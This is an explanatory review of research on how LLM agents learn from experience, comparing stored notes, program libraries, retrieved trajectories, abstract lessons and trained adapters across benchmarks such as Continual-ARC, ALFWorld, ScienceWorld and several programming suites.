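DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, dates from a 2011 paper by Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Andrew Bagnell. In simpler forms of imitation, a student trains on situations its teacher reached. A weaker student soon makes a mistake the teacher would have avoided, and it has no example of how to recover. With DAgger, the student acts, and the teacher shows what it would have done in each situation the student reached. DAgger adds these answers to a dataset and trains the student on all of it as the student continues to act.

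Here, Qwen played the stream in prime-agent. At each step, GLM read what Qwen had read, plus a page of general playing advice that Qwen never saw, and wrote its own reply, including its reasoning. After the first 24 instances, the system ran a round of training after each new instance, using all the replies so far. By the end, GLM had supplied 21,047 usable replies containing 21.3 million tokens, about 162 times what fits in Qwen's context window. Training cost about $1,180, and GLM's replies cost another $71.

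### Results on seen and unseen tasks

With Qwen, the shares saved were as follows, with 95% intervals in parentheses:

| What Qwen kept | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes, harness as shipped | −0.01 (−0.04 to 0.03) | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.03) |
| Its own notes, guided harness | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.13) | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.03) |
| Teacher's notes, no guidance | 0.06 (−0.01 to 0.14) | 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.07) |
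| Teacher's notes, guidance for teacher and student | 0.34 (0.26 to 0.42) | −0.05 (−0.10 to 0.00) |
| Demonstration cache | 0.37 (0.26 to 0.51) | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.03) |
| Program library | 0.65 (0.46 to 0.86) | 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.09) |
| Adapter | 0.57 (0.48 to 0.67) | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.35) |

The adapter and the program library did about equally well on familiar tasks, each with a share learned of 0.43 during the stream. Only the adapter clearly helped with unfamiliar tasks, raising the proportion of held-out tasks that Qwen solved from 19% to 49%.

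GLM, the stronger model, kept more useful records for itself:

| What GLM kept | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes, harness as shipped (three runs) | 0.25 (0.17 to 0.33) | 0.08 (0.03 to 0.12) |
| Its own notes, guided harness | 0.74 (0.64 to 0.84) | 0.07 (−0.02 to 0.16) |
| Demonstration cache | 0.44 (0.34 to 0.57) | −0.02 (−0.11 to 0.06) |
| Program library | 0.81 (0.59 to 1.00) | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.14) |

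GLM's unguided notes helped slightly on unseen tasks. The first run showed no saving, and Lenton and colleagues established one only after two more runs and many repeats of the test. Stored experience therefore sometimes transfers in this benchmark, but the effect is less than a third of what the adapter achieved with Qwen. Expert guidance tripled GLM's saving on familiar tasks but had no measurable benefit on new ones.

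GLM also had less room to improve, because it already solved nearly every held-out task and much of what it spent went on demonstrations it needed to learn the rule. Qwen failed most of the tasks, so it had far more to gain, but its notes still had no measurable effect.

A third model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, ran in prime-agent and two other harnesses, hermes-agent and openclaw. As shipped, none of the harnesses made a measurable saving on either test at any of three levels of reasoning effort. With expert guidance and high effort, all three saved between 0.62 and 0.72 on seen tasks. On unseen tasks, no saving remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and a few of the methods did measurably worse than with an empty memory.

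### Why the notes did so little

Lenton and colleagues looked through the stored entries to find out what had gone wrong. In the first run with GLM, the agent had saved 106 entries, including a written rule for each of the 25 tasks. But the harness, prime-agent, shows at most six entries at the start of an instance, and it picks them before the agent sees the task. The agent returned 154 times to a task that already had an entry, but the harness showed that entry on only 40 of those returns. On those 40, the agent used 10.6% of the budget and solved every instance. On the other 114, it used 23.7%, about as much as with no memory.

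The harnesses lost GPT-6 Luna's experience in different ways. In prime-agent, an entry lasts only for the current session unless the agent chooses to save it permanently, which it never did in 600 sessions. In hermes-agent, the agent loaded skill files on almost every return, but these mostly held general advice that did not lower its costs. In openclaw, a scheduled process was supposed to move useful memories into a permanent file, but it required evidence that the agent had already searched for a memory several times, and no memory met that condition.

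These are faults in particular products, and some are easy to fix. When Lenton and colleagues asked GPT-6 Luna after every instance to store anything that might help later, prime-agent's saving on seen tasks rose from zero to 0.42. The same request made no measurable difference with Qwen. A setup error had also disabled some of prime-agent's built-in tools, including one for reviewing its notes, but when Lenton and colleagues replayed some streams with the tools working, they found no difference beyond chance. Lenton's employer, Unify, builds agent systems but did not make any of the harnesses in the study.

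Qwen often failed to open good notes. When only GLM had guidance, Qwen opened the stored program for the current task in just seven of the last 50 instances. When both had guidance, it did so in 30 of the 50. The program was right for the new grid in 27 of those cases, yet Qwen solved only 17. In two cases it made a mistake retyping the grid before running the program on it.

To remove these obstacles, Lenton and colleagues put all 71 of the teacher's saved files, about 89,000 tokens, into Qwen's prompt. The saving on seen tasks rose from 0.34 to 0.64, as high as the adapter's. On unseen tasks it was 0.02, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.07. This is the study's most informative test of notes because it rules out poor retrieval as the reason they failed to help on unseen tasks. The higher saving on seen tasks shows that Qwen could use the files when they were in its prompt.

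### One program per task

The more likely explanation is that most of the files were programs or demonstrations for a single task, and a program that draws diagonal lines doesn't help with a puzzle about counting objects. Before trying the full set of files, Lenton and colleagues asked GLM to write a letter teaching Qwen whatever would help most in future, including on unseen tasks. The 1,784-token letter was in Qwen's prompt throughout both tests. It saved 0.25 on seen tasks, but Qwen did slightly worse with it on unseen tasks, at −0.05.

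They also told GLM to build its programs from small, reusable functions and to keep those functions in a shared file. By the end of the stream, the file had 75 functions, and all 25 programs used it. But 21 of the programs each called a single function that contained the whole solution to their task, and only one function appeared in more than one program. GLM was still keeping one solution per task, and the shared file produced no saving on unseen tasks.

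Lenton and colleagues gave GLM a ready-made library of the 131 functions behind the stream's rules. GLM used them in fewer than 10% of test instances and saved no points. Even a model that used the functions well would have saved few points, because GLM spent 1.86 of its average 2.60 points per held-out task on demonstrations. The functions might reduce wrong answers, but the agent would still need examples to learn which rule applied.

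Written lessons might still help with a new ARC task despite these failures, which Lenton and colleagues attribute to the learners they tested. They cite ArcMemo, a 2025 system that stored more general concepts from solved puzzles and did better than the same model without memory.

### The same teacher for notes and weights

The adapter beat the notes with the same teacher (GLM), student (Qwen), harness and stream, so its advantage did not come from a better teacher. This comparison is much fairer than one between Qwen's adapter and notes that Qwen wrote itself.

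But the teacher supplied different information in each case. Its files recorded solutions to 25 tasks in about 89,000 tokens. To train the adapter, it demonstrated what to do at more than 21,000 moments in Qwen's own play, including just after Qwen's mistakes, and explained its reasoning each time, which produced about 240 times as much text. Training has an advantage here because no context window in the study could have held all of that text. A memory system could, however, have stored the teacher's replies and retrieved the few most relevant ones at each step. Lenton and colleagues did not try this, so they have shown that training on step-by-step guidance beats a teacher's notes, but not that storing experience in weights beats storing the same experience as text.

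GLM could solve about 95% of the held-out tasks before it had seen any of the stream, so the adapter probably gave Qwen some of the puzzle-solving skill that GLM already had and demonstrated on the 25 tasks. An agent without a stronger teacher would have to discover better methods from its own successes and failures, which is what people usually mean by learning from experience.

Lenton and colleagues' other attempts at training failed. They tried a policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning, but Qwen won so few games that learning stalled early. They also tried self-distillation, with GLM's move in place of notes, but Qwen often treated the teacher's move as one it had already made, and it played worse than before training. Better versions of either method might work, but the positive result depends on a teacher that can specify what to do at every step.

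### What the adapter learned

Part of the adapter's gain came from learning to operate the harness. Untrained Qwen solved 18% of the held-out tasks in the prime-agent harness but 31% in a plain loop with no tools. In the harness, it abandoned about two thirds of its test instances after repeatedly failing to write an action that the system could read. The trained version still abandoned 42% of the held-out instances.

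The plain loop is therefore a useful second baseline. On the held-out test, untrained Qwen used about 73% of the budget in the plain loop, and Qwen with the adapter used 60% in prime-agent. Measured against the plain loop, the adapter's saving would be about 0.17 instead of 0.29. This is still an improvement, and the trained model also solved more tasks, 49% against 31%.

Lenton and colleagues checked another explanation by giving untrained Qwen the page of playing advice that GLM had read while teaching. The advice alone saved 0.09 on unseen tasks, and the adapter saved a further 0.19. Some of the benefit seems to come from a simple change of habit. Untrained Qwen answered before seeing any demonstration in 35% of instances, compared with 5% when it had the advice and none when it had the adapter. Looking at an example before guessing is a reasoning behaviour that applies to every ARC task,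 and the written advice was enough to produce most of this change. However, the advice came from the researchers, not from the agent's experience.

The cause of the remaining 0.19 is less clear. Lenton and colleagues conclude that Qwen also learned something fundamental about ARC. The trained model may have become better at working out rules or at checking its answers, but the scores do not show which.

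The researchers had used 23 of the 100 held-out tasks while choosing the adapter's settings. Without those tasks, the saving is 0.27, so the overlap had little effect.

### Learning from more users

A deployed agent may learn from many people at once. Lenton and colleagues simulated this by giving two or four users 25 different tasks each and training a single adapter on all the users' games.

| Users | Practice tasks | Saved on seen tasks | Saved on unseen tasks |
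|---|---|---|---|
| One | 25 | 0.57 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.35) |
| Two | 50 | 0.55 | 0.40 (0.34 to 0.47) |
| Four | 100 | 0.51 | 0.39 (0.33 to 0.46) |

Going from two users to four brought no gain on unseen tasks, apparently because each round of training stopped too early. A round ended after 30 steps without improvement. Thirty steps covered about a tenth of the final data with one user, but only a fiftieth with four. When the researchers trained a new adapter on all four users' data at once, the saving rose to 0.46. The program library was also given 100 tasks with four users, and its saving on unseen tasks was −0.03.

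This fits the idea that training extracts what many experiences have in common, while a memory store only accumulates separate solutions. But the amount of practice increased along with its variety, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

The adapter results come from one training run for each number of users, and the intervals do not include variation between runs. That variation can be large, since GLM's unguided notes saved 0.12, 0.29 and 0.37 on seen tasks in three runs of the same stream. The adapter helped on unseen tasks with one, two and four users, which is reassuring.

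All the adapter experiments used a small model on the easiest of the benchmark's three sets of tasks. On the second set, which uses harder puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, Lenton and colleagues have tested only methods that store text or programs. With Kimi K3.1 Pro, the program library saved 0.92 on seen tasks and −0.02 on unseen ones. The gap between seen and unseen tasks is even wider on this set, but nobody has yet measured what training would do there.

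### A second comparison, on household and science tasks

In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) compare memory with training in another way. They used ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores, and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, and split the task types in each into an easy group and a hard group. In ALFWorld, for example, the easy group includes cleaning an object and putting it somewhere, while the hard group includes heating or cooling an object, or moving two of them. They trained adapters on successful examples of the easy tasks, all from a scripted expert. The memory system stored whole trajectories from the same expert and showed the agent the two most relevant ones.

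The main results favour memory in most cases. On hard ALFWorld tasks, Mistral's Ministral 3 8B solved 47.5% with retrieved trajectories and 34.4% with an adapter. But the memory store included solutions to the hard types of task, which the adapter had never trained on, so only the adapter had to generalise to new types.

Ferraz and colleagues also report results for a store that contained only easy tasks, which gives a much closer match. The percentages of hard tasks solved were:

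| Model and environment | No experience | Retrieved easy tasks | Adapter trained on easy tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B, ALFWorld | 0.0 | 11.5 | 34.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ALFWorld | 23.0 | 54.1 | 21.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B, ALFWorld | 0.0 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| Ministral 3 8B, ScienceWorld | 5.1 | 12.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ScienceWorld | 3.1 | 0.0 | 7.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B, ScienceWorld | 4.7 | 1.6 | 6.3 |

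The adapter did better than memory in four of the six comparisons, but most of the differences were small. On ScienceWorld, its lead was between two and five tasks out of 64. The only large differences were for Ministral, which did much better with the adapter, and Qwen, which did much better with memory.

Ferraz and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already been trained on ALFWorld tasks or something very close to them. Without any stored experience, it solved 30% of ALFWorld tasks, while a closely related long-context version solved 5%. On hard tasks, the long-context version did better with the adapter (23.0%) than with one retrieved trajectory (14.8%), the reverse of Qwen's result. If they are right, the retrieved examples may have helped Qwen draw on earlier training, which would still be useful but would not show that the examples taught it a new kind of task.

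Training on easy tasks did not generalise well either. With its adapter, Ministral solved 98.6% of the easy ALFWorld tasks but about a third of the hard ones. Qwen did slightly worse on the hard tasks with its adapter than without training. An adapter, like a skill file, can encode a narrow routine. The ALFWorld practice tasks were of only three types, so the adapters had little variety to learn from.

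The two methods are also imperfectly matched, because the store included some of the expert's failures while the adapters trained only on its successes. The agent read raw trajectories, and lessons might have transferred better or worse. *Memory Tax* (2026) compares these forms of memory using Qwen3.5-4B, taking experience from one part of each benchmark and testing on another. On web tasks, workflows or strategies drawn from trajectories could beat the raw trajectories, but on tool-use tasks several of these methods did worse.

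### Training the agent to use retrieved experience

Ferraz and colleagues got their best results by combining adapter training with retrieval. They again trained adapters on easy tasks, but put two retrieved trajectories in the context of every training example. This let the agent practise using experience other than its own while it learned the tasks. During testing, the store included examples of the hard task types.

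| Model | Ordinary adapter, no retrieval | Ordinary adapter, with retrieval | Adapter trained with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 34.4% | 67.2% | 88.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.6% | 3.3% | 73.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21.3% | 70.5% | 90.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, long-context version | 23.0% | 68.9% | 91.8% |

These are success rates on hard ALFWorld tasks. With an ordinary adapter, Gemma failed almost every task even though it had relevant examples in its context. It did much better after practice at using such examples. Lampinen and colleagues similarly found that their small models needed practice at using facts in the context. The combination of examples and practice was much less successful on ScienceWorld, where it raised Ministral to 42.2% but left Gemma at 6.2%.

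The agent was not trained on the hard tasks, but its memory contained solved examples of the same types, so these high scores do not show that it could solve the tasks without such examples. Ferraz and colleagues therefore tested Ministral with less helpful memories. On ALFWorld, the adapter trained with retrieval was still generally the best of their methods even when the memory held only easy tasks. When the memory was empty, it no longer outperformed an ordinary adapter.

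Another test used a store that contained only the agent's own first attempt at the task. On ALFWorld, all 61 first attempts had failed, but reading them substantially improved the second attempts. On ScienceWorld, reading the first attempt made the second one worse.

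## Which kinds of lesson carry over to other tasks

GLM's files in Continual-ARC may have failed to help with new puzzles because most covered only one puzzle, rather than because external memory cannot carry experience to new tasks. Researchers can test this by storing the same experience in different forms, from complete trajectories to short pieces of advice, and then giving the agent a different task.

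### Forward and backward transfer

Hu, Long and Wang (2026), in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, borrowed two measures from research on models that learn a series of tasks. Suppose an agent practises task A and then task B, adding to the same store throughout. Forward transfer is the effect of the earlier practice on the later task:

FWT(A→B) = Acc_B(A, then B) − Acc_B(B only),

where Acc_B is the success rate on held-out instances of B. Backward transfer is the effect of the later practice on the earlier task:

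BWT(A→B) = Acc_A(A, then B) − Acc_A(A only).

If an agent solves 90% of task A's test instances after practising A, and 85% after then practising task B, backward transfer is −5 percentage points. Researchers call a negative value forgetting, although an agent with an external store still has its old entries. The harness may now retrieve newer ones instead.

Both measures compare a store filled by two tasks with a store filled by one, rather than with the no-memory baseline. An agent can therefore show negative forward transfer and still do much better than it would with no memory.

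### When the new task has an extra step

Hu and colleagues paired an easier task with a harder one in each of two environments, ALFWorld and BabyAI. In ALFWorld, the easier task is to put an object somewhere, and the harder one is to put a clean object somewhere. In BabyAI, a simulation of rooms joined by doors, the easier task mixes three kinds of instruction (go to something, pick something up, open a door), and the harder one is always to find an object.

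The agent, running on Qwen-Plus, practised 200 instances of one task and then 200 of the other. Before each instance, a keyword search retrieved the record whose original task best matched the new one. In one condition, the records were full trajectories, typically 20 to 50 turns long. In the other, a language model had reduced each trajectory to about three lessons, such as advice to look for a bowl on countertops and tables first. Both stores included failed attempts as well as successful ones.

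The success rates on 100 held-out instances of the harder task, averaged over two runs, were:

| | No memory | Practised the harder task only | Practised the easier task first | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, trajectories | 54% | 80.5% | 71.0% | −9.5 |
| ALFWorld, lessons | 54% | 65.5% | 72.0% | +6.5 |
| BabyAI, trajectories | 49% | 53.5% | 46.0% | −7.5 |
| BabyAI, lessons | 49% | 46.0% | 55.0% | +9.0 |

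In both environments, practice on the easier task lowered the agent's later score when it retrieved trajectories and raised it when it retrieved lessons. One failure illustrates a likely reason. The agent had to put a clean bowl in the fridge, and it retrieved a trajectory in which it had taken a bowl to the right place and put it down, with no cleaning step because that task didn't need one. It reasoned that the new bowl was probably clean already because it had been on a dining table, "a clean surface", so it put the bowl in the fridge unwashed and failed. When it used lessons instead, it washed the bowl first.

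When the agent practised the harder task first, the form of the memory made little difference. In ALFWorld, forward transfer to the easier task was −0.5 points for trajectories and −2.5 for lessons; in BabyAI, it was +7.0 and +7.5. For example, a routine that includes cleaning still gets a bowl into the fridge, with one unnecessary step. Detail from another task therefore does the most harm when the new task requires something that the old routine leaves out.

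Backward transfer was close to zero when the easier task came first. When the harder task came first, later practice on the easier one lowered the harder task's score in ALFWorld by 5.5 points with trajectories and 3.5 with lessons. In BabyAI, it lowered the score by 4.0 points with trajectories but raised it by 3.5 with lessons.

### What the differences leave out

The success rates are less one-sided than the signs in the last column of the table, which make trajectories look harmful and lessons helpful. In ALFWorld, an agent that practised only the harder task did 15 points better with trajectories than with lessons. When the agent practised the easier task first, this advantage disappeared, and both versions finished at 71% or 72%, far above the 54% it reached without memory.

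BabyAI gives stronger evidence against trajectories, since the agent that used them after both tasks scored three points below the agent with no memory. But an agent that had practised only the harder task and used its lessons solved 46%, which was also three points below the no-memory baseline. The nine points of forward transfer raised the score with lessons to six points above the baseline.

Hu and colleagues also divided the harder task's test instances into those the agent could solve without memory and those it could not. In ALFWorld, with trajectories stored as memory, earlier practice on the easier task raised success on the first group by 4.6 points and lowered it on the second by 26.1 points, or about 12 of 46 instances. They conclude that negative transfer falls mainly on hard cases. The drop is relative to a store filled only with trajectories from the harder task, which had been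 especially useful on the second group. By definition, the agent without memory had failed all 46 of those instances. Practice on the easier task therefore reduced the benefit of memory on them but did not make the agent worse than it was without memory.

By the time of the test, the store also held 200 records from the harder task, so the experiment partly tests retrieval from a mixed store. An instruction to put a clean bowl in the fridge shares nearly all its words with an instruction to put a bowl in the fridge, so a keyword search can easily return the wrong one. In another example, the agent succeeded because it retrieved a lesson that the cleaning command works only at a sink. That lesson almost certainly came from practice on the cleaning task, so the example does not show advice carrying over from one task to another.

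With 100 test instances and two runs, differences of seven or eight points could be partly due to chance. The pattern is more credible because it appears in both environments, but Hu and colleagues tested only one model and one pair of tasks in each.

### How to divide and search the store

Hu and colleagues then kept the lessons and changed how the agent stored and retrieved them. In the first arrangement, all the lessons from one attempt formed a single bundle, as in the experiment above. In the second, each lesson was a separate entry with its own description of when to use it, and the agent received the three best matches. The third stored lessons separately too, but searched again every four steps. All three supplied about three lessons at a time. After practice on the easier task and then the harder one, the results on the harder task were:

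| | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld forward transfer | BabyAI success | BabyAI forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundled lessons | 72.0% | +6.5 | 55.0% | +9.0 |
| Separate lessons | 53.0% | −2.0 | 47.0% | +15.0 |
| Separate lessons, repeated searches | 78.0% | −1.5 | 45.5% | −2.5 |

Forward transfer is a poor measure of which arrangement works best here. Separate lessons had the largest positive transfer in BabyAI only because their success rate without the earlier practice was so low, at 32%. Even after that practice, they did worse than the agent with no memory. In ALFWorld, repeated searches had slightly negative transfer but by far the highest success rate.

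The starting point in BabyAI was low because finding an object always involves much the same search through rooms, so 200 attempts produced many nearly identical lessons, and the requests were just as similar. In a store built only from this task, Hu and colleagues found that 88.5% of searches of the store returned the same top entry, and 240 retrieved items included only 13 different ones. Practice on the easier task helped because its three kinds of instruction had produced more varied lessons.

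Those varied lessons then became hard to retrieve. After the agent practised finding objects, advice about searching rooms filled the store of separate lessons, and performance on the original task dropped by ten points, a drop that did not occur with bundled lessons.

In ALFWorld, separating the lessons may have broken up a strategy whose steps belong together, such as finding, taking, cleaning and placing an object. Repeated searches could compensate by supplying advice about each step when the agent reached it. In one run, an agent that had picked up an egg retrieved advice to go to a sink before trying to clean anything, and it went to the sink. The arrangements also stored different lessons, because the advice an agent receives during practice affects how it behaves and therefore which lessons it produces. The experiment cannot separate the effect of these differences from the effect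 of the search itself.

### Lessons from other kinds of programming

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, tested a larger change of task than cleaning a bowl before putting it away. They tested an agent on each of six programming benchmarks, using a memory store that contained only experience from the other five. The benchmarks range from short exercises to reproducing the results of astrophysics papers.

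They wrote each experience in four formats. A trajectory contained the agent's commands and their results. A workflow kept only the commands that seemed reusable. A summary described the attempt and why it succeeded or failed. A lesson followed ReasoningBank's format, and its writer was told to leave out specific files and details. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and received the three closest memories for each new task. It had three attempts, and the task counted as solved if any of them succeeded.

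Kim and colleagues report the results as proportions, from which the number of tasks solved can be worked out:

| Benchmark | Tasks | No memory | Trajectories | Lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 (competition problems) | 100 | 91 | 94 | 93 |
| Aider Polyglot (exercises in several languages) | 100 | 47 | 49 | 47 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software faults) | 100 | 73 | 77 | 77 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 89 | 28 | 24 | 32 |
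| ReplicationBench (astrophysics papers) | 90 | 10 | 11 | 17 |
| MLGym-Bench (machine-learning research) | 12 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| All | 491 | 257 | 262 | 275 |

The average rose from 0.523 to 0.538 with workflows, 0.546 with summaries and 0.560 with lessons, so it increased with each step from concrete records to general advice. Lessons also raised DeepSeek V3.2's score by 2.6 points and Qwen3-Coder's by 1.8.

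The gain is small and uneven. Of the 18 additional tasks that GPT-5 mini solved with lessons, seven came from ReplicationBench. The largest percentage-point improvement, 8.3 on MLGym-Bench, came from solving one more task out of 12. The overall gain is half as large when measured by the success rate of individual attempts, which rose from 43.5% without memory to 45.4% with lessons.

With trajectories in memory, the agent solved five more tasks overall than it did without memory, although it solved four fewer on Terminal-Bench and one fewer on MLGym-Bench. On the two benchmarks of short programming problems, it did slightly better with trajectories than with lessons.

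Kim and colleagues compared lessons with other lessons to separate the effect of abstraction from that of format. They asked a language model to guess the original task from each lesson alone. The 30% of lessons that revealed the most about their original task formed the specific store, and the 30% that revealed the least formed the general store. Across three benchmarks, the general store scored 0.534 and the specific store 0.523. This agrees with their hypothesis, but a difference of 1.1 points is too small to support it strongly.

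They also offer a mathematical argument. It treats the vector of a memory m as the sum of a general part, z_inv(m), and a part specific to its original domain, z_sp(m). If e(x) is the vector of a new task x, the usefulness of the memory is proportional to

e(x) · z_inv(m) − e(x) · z_sp(m).

Because of the minus sign, the formula counts any match between the new task and the memory's specific details against the memory. Its conclusion that a more abstract memory is always more useful depends on this assumption that details do harm. The assumption may be fair for an unfamiliar domain, but it is wrong for tasks of the same kind, where Hu and colleagues' agent gained 15 points more from trajectories than from lessons.

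### What transferred, and what went wrong

Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 examine the tasks that the agent solved only when it had lessons, and classify how the lessons had helped. Specific algorithms and programming techniques accounted for only 5.5% of the benefits. Most of the rest came from routines for working carefully, such as inspecting the code before editing it, making small changes, writing a quick test, and checking the required output format.

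In one example, the agent had to correct a fault in Django, a large web framework. Without memory, it made a quick change that failed the tests. With memory, it retrieved a lesson from a competition problem that recommended checking a fix by writing small tests inside a terminal command. It cited the lesson in its reasoning and solved the task. The two tasks had almost nothing in common except that both required changing code and verifying the result. However, some tasks would have changed from failure to success by chance, and a classifier that looks for a benefit from memory in every such case will tend to find one.

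The routines were also useful partly because all six benchmarks shared a harness. Some lessons covered how to submit an answer or write a file from the command line without breaking its syntax. These lessons are about the agent's working environment and would be of little use to an agent that books flights. Kim and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence of transfer between kinds of programming, but little evidence of transfer outside it.

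Another comparison supports their account of what transferred. In their tests on three of the benchmarks, their own system averaged 0.630 with 431 lessons from other benchmarks, while ReasoningBank averaged 0.601 with 97 lessons from the same benchmark. If solutions to similar problems had been the main help, lessons from the same benchmark should have worked better. However, the store of lessons from other benchmarks was more than four times as large, and Kim and colleagues found that scores rose with store size.

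When memory made the agent fail a task it could otherwise solve, it was usually because the retrieved memory didn't fit the task or the agent adapted it badly. In one C++ exercise, the agent retrieved a workflow for creating a single file in the R language and overwrote the project's existing files without looking at how they fitted together. General advice also caused failures. One lesson recommended checking that datasets and model files exist before starting a resource-intensive experiment. When the agent had to improve a program that learns to navigate a maze, it took this lesson as a reason to do only a short trial run, and submitted poor results. Lessons about testing sometimes led it to trust its own superficial checks and overlook part of the specification.

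Two attempts to improve retrieval reduced the gain from memory. The agent averaged 0.584 on three benchmarks without memory and 0.630 with plain similarity search. It averaged only 0.598 when a language model chose the best three of 20 candidate memories, and 0.608 when the model rewrote the memories to suit the new task. Kim and colleagues suggest that it is hard to know at the start of a long task what advice will be needed later.

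### Separating the memory system from its contents

An agent may do better after moving to a new domain because of its old experiences or because its memory system records new ones well. *Memory Transplants for LLM Agents* varied these two factors independently. Agents moved from programming problems in LiveCodeBench to competition mathematics in MATH, carrying over their stored experiences, the design of their memory system, both or neither. The study covered five memory systems and two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B.

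When the agents could only read their stored programming experience, not add to it, they did little better than with no memory. Moving a design had different effects on different systems, and no type of design was consistently better. Gains reached 15 points for the weaker model and seven for the stronger one.

Programming and mathematics problems have less in common than Kim and colleagues' benchmarks do. An agent solving an equation has no project files to inspect, so it can't use a routine for editing code safely. Both models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the results may not apply to current models.

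*Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* (2026) reports more encouraging results for memory designs. Its system, AutoMMemo, automatically searches for a good way to store and retrieve experience. Designs it found on one benchmark often beat both the no-memory baseline and the best standard design on another. But the best design for a benchmark was usually the one found on that benchmark, so even the way an agent stores and retrieves experience seems to be partly specific to the task.

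### Detail and abstraction

Detailed records help most when the new task closely resembles the old one, but they mislead when an important step differs. General advice is safer to reuse, but a capable model may already know most of it. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the same trade-off in *STRATA*, calling abstract lessons "safer but weaker" than procedures an agent can execute.

Retrieving a lesson can hurt an agent when two tasks look similar but have different goals. This happened on one family of tasks in ScienceWorld, where an agent can lose points for a harmful action. The built-in memory of hermes-agent, one of the harnesses tested in Continual-ARC, retrieved a procedure for a similar-looking task with a different goal. The agent copied it and scored −100 with one model and −80 with another, whereas it solved the task without memory.

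Zhu and colleagues tried to store detailed procedures without leading the agent to misapply them. Their system links procedures with opposite purposes, such as heating and cooling, and warns the agent not to confuse them. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the system scored 96.7 on ScienceWorld, compared with 90.4 for ReasoningBank's lessons and 80.6 for no memory. Without the warnings it scored 78.7, slightly worse than no memory. This fits the trade-off well, but the test had only 23 tasks, and the researchers wrote the list of opposites by hand. In WebArena, where few tasks have an obvious opposite, the warnings added only 1.8 points.

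A detailed record of earlier work is not always useful, even when the new task closely matches the old one. *VibeMemBench* (2026) contains 111 programming tasks, each with a history of earlier work on the same code repository. For each task, its makers wrote a short lesson that named the cause of an earlier fault and how to correct it, and they kept the task only if the lesson helped a reference model. The lessons raised the success rates of five other models by 0 to 4.5 points, and all of these gains were small enough to be due to chance.

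Four existing memory systems did worse with the same histories. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and system, the agent did no better than it did without memory. The systems usually found relevant work but recorded it badly. Two stored long stretches of raw transcript. One 334-line record led an agent to edit the wrong file, and the agent went from four successes in four attempts to none. Deleting lines at random from such records helped almost as much as deleting the lines that looked like stray instructions, so the records' length seems to have been a large part of the problem. The other two systems extracted short facts, but often reduced a specific correction to a generic sentence. A lesson can therefore be too abstract to help even with another task in the same repository.

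The losses in VibeMemBench fell mostly on tasks that the agent could already solve, which seems to contradict Hu and colleagues' finding about hard cases. This is largely because the two studies made different comparisons. VibeMemBench compares each agent with one that has no memory, so memory cannot worsen results on a task that the agent always fails without it. Hu and colleagues compared two agents that both had memories, so either could do worse than the other on hard tasks.

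Transfer also depends on whether the new tasks still contain the problem the advice addresses. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), skill files drawn from failures on 16 practice tasks raised success on 86 new tasks by 9 to 17 points. The benefit disappeared where the new tasks no longer produced the kind of failure the files corrected.

Experiments that corrupted the abstract advice in agents' memories suggest that it adds little. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the memories of ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet, which gave their agents both trajectories and general lessons. Replacing the trajectories with irrelevant ones sharply lowered scores on most tasks, but corrupting the lessons or replacing them with meaningless symbols usually made almost no difference.

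Zhao and colleagues then tested ReasoningBank, which supplies only lessons. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four WebArena sites they tried, but replacing them with irrelevant advice or strings of symbols had little effect, and sometimes slightly raised the score. The pattern was similar with stronger models, including Gemini 3 Pro. Individual lessons may still have mattered, if gains on some tasks cancelled losses on others. When they examined tasks that an agent solved only without the lessons, they found that the advice had often led it to stray from the user's request or assume the wrong page layout.

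Relevant advice may improve an agent's first solution without improving its final one. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, cards about related forecasting tasks gave three of the four models tested a better first solution than cards from unrelated work, by 2.6 to 5.9 points, but none of the three had a clearly better final solution. With Sonnet, the fourth model, very specific cards kept the agent working with a weaker type of forecasting model.

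## Why correct lessons from failure still do not generalise

Some stored lessons fail to help because they are wrong. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao and colleagues removed the wrong lessons from agents' memories by hand. The remaining lessons, all drawn from failed attempts, helped the agents solve tasks they had just failed but mostly did not help with new tasks. Other researchers have had much more success with lessons from failure, so this result needs a closer look.

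### Learning from failures alone

Zhao and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent can learn before it has any successes to build on. Each agent starts with an empty store, and its model's weights stay fixed. After every attempt, the benchmark's grader tells the program running the experiment whether the agent succeeded. The store S then changes only if it failed:

S_t = S_{t−1} after a success,

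S_t = U(S_{t−1}, τ_t) after a failure,

where τ_t is the trajectory on task t and U is the memory system's own way of updating the store. The program never passes the verdict to the agent. The agent can see ordinary error messages, but it isn't told that an attempt failed or that it will reflect only on failures.

To make the practice tasks hard, the researchers ran each model three times without memory on a pool of tasks and kept only those it failed every time. They aimed for 200 such tasks in ALFWorld, 50 in a corrected version of Tau-squared-Bench, 80 in WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 30 on each of four sites in a corrected version of WebArena. They did not filter the held-out tasks this way, so the models could already solve many of them.

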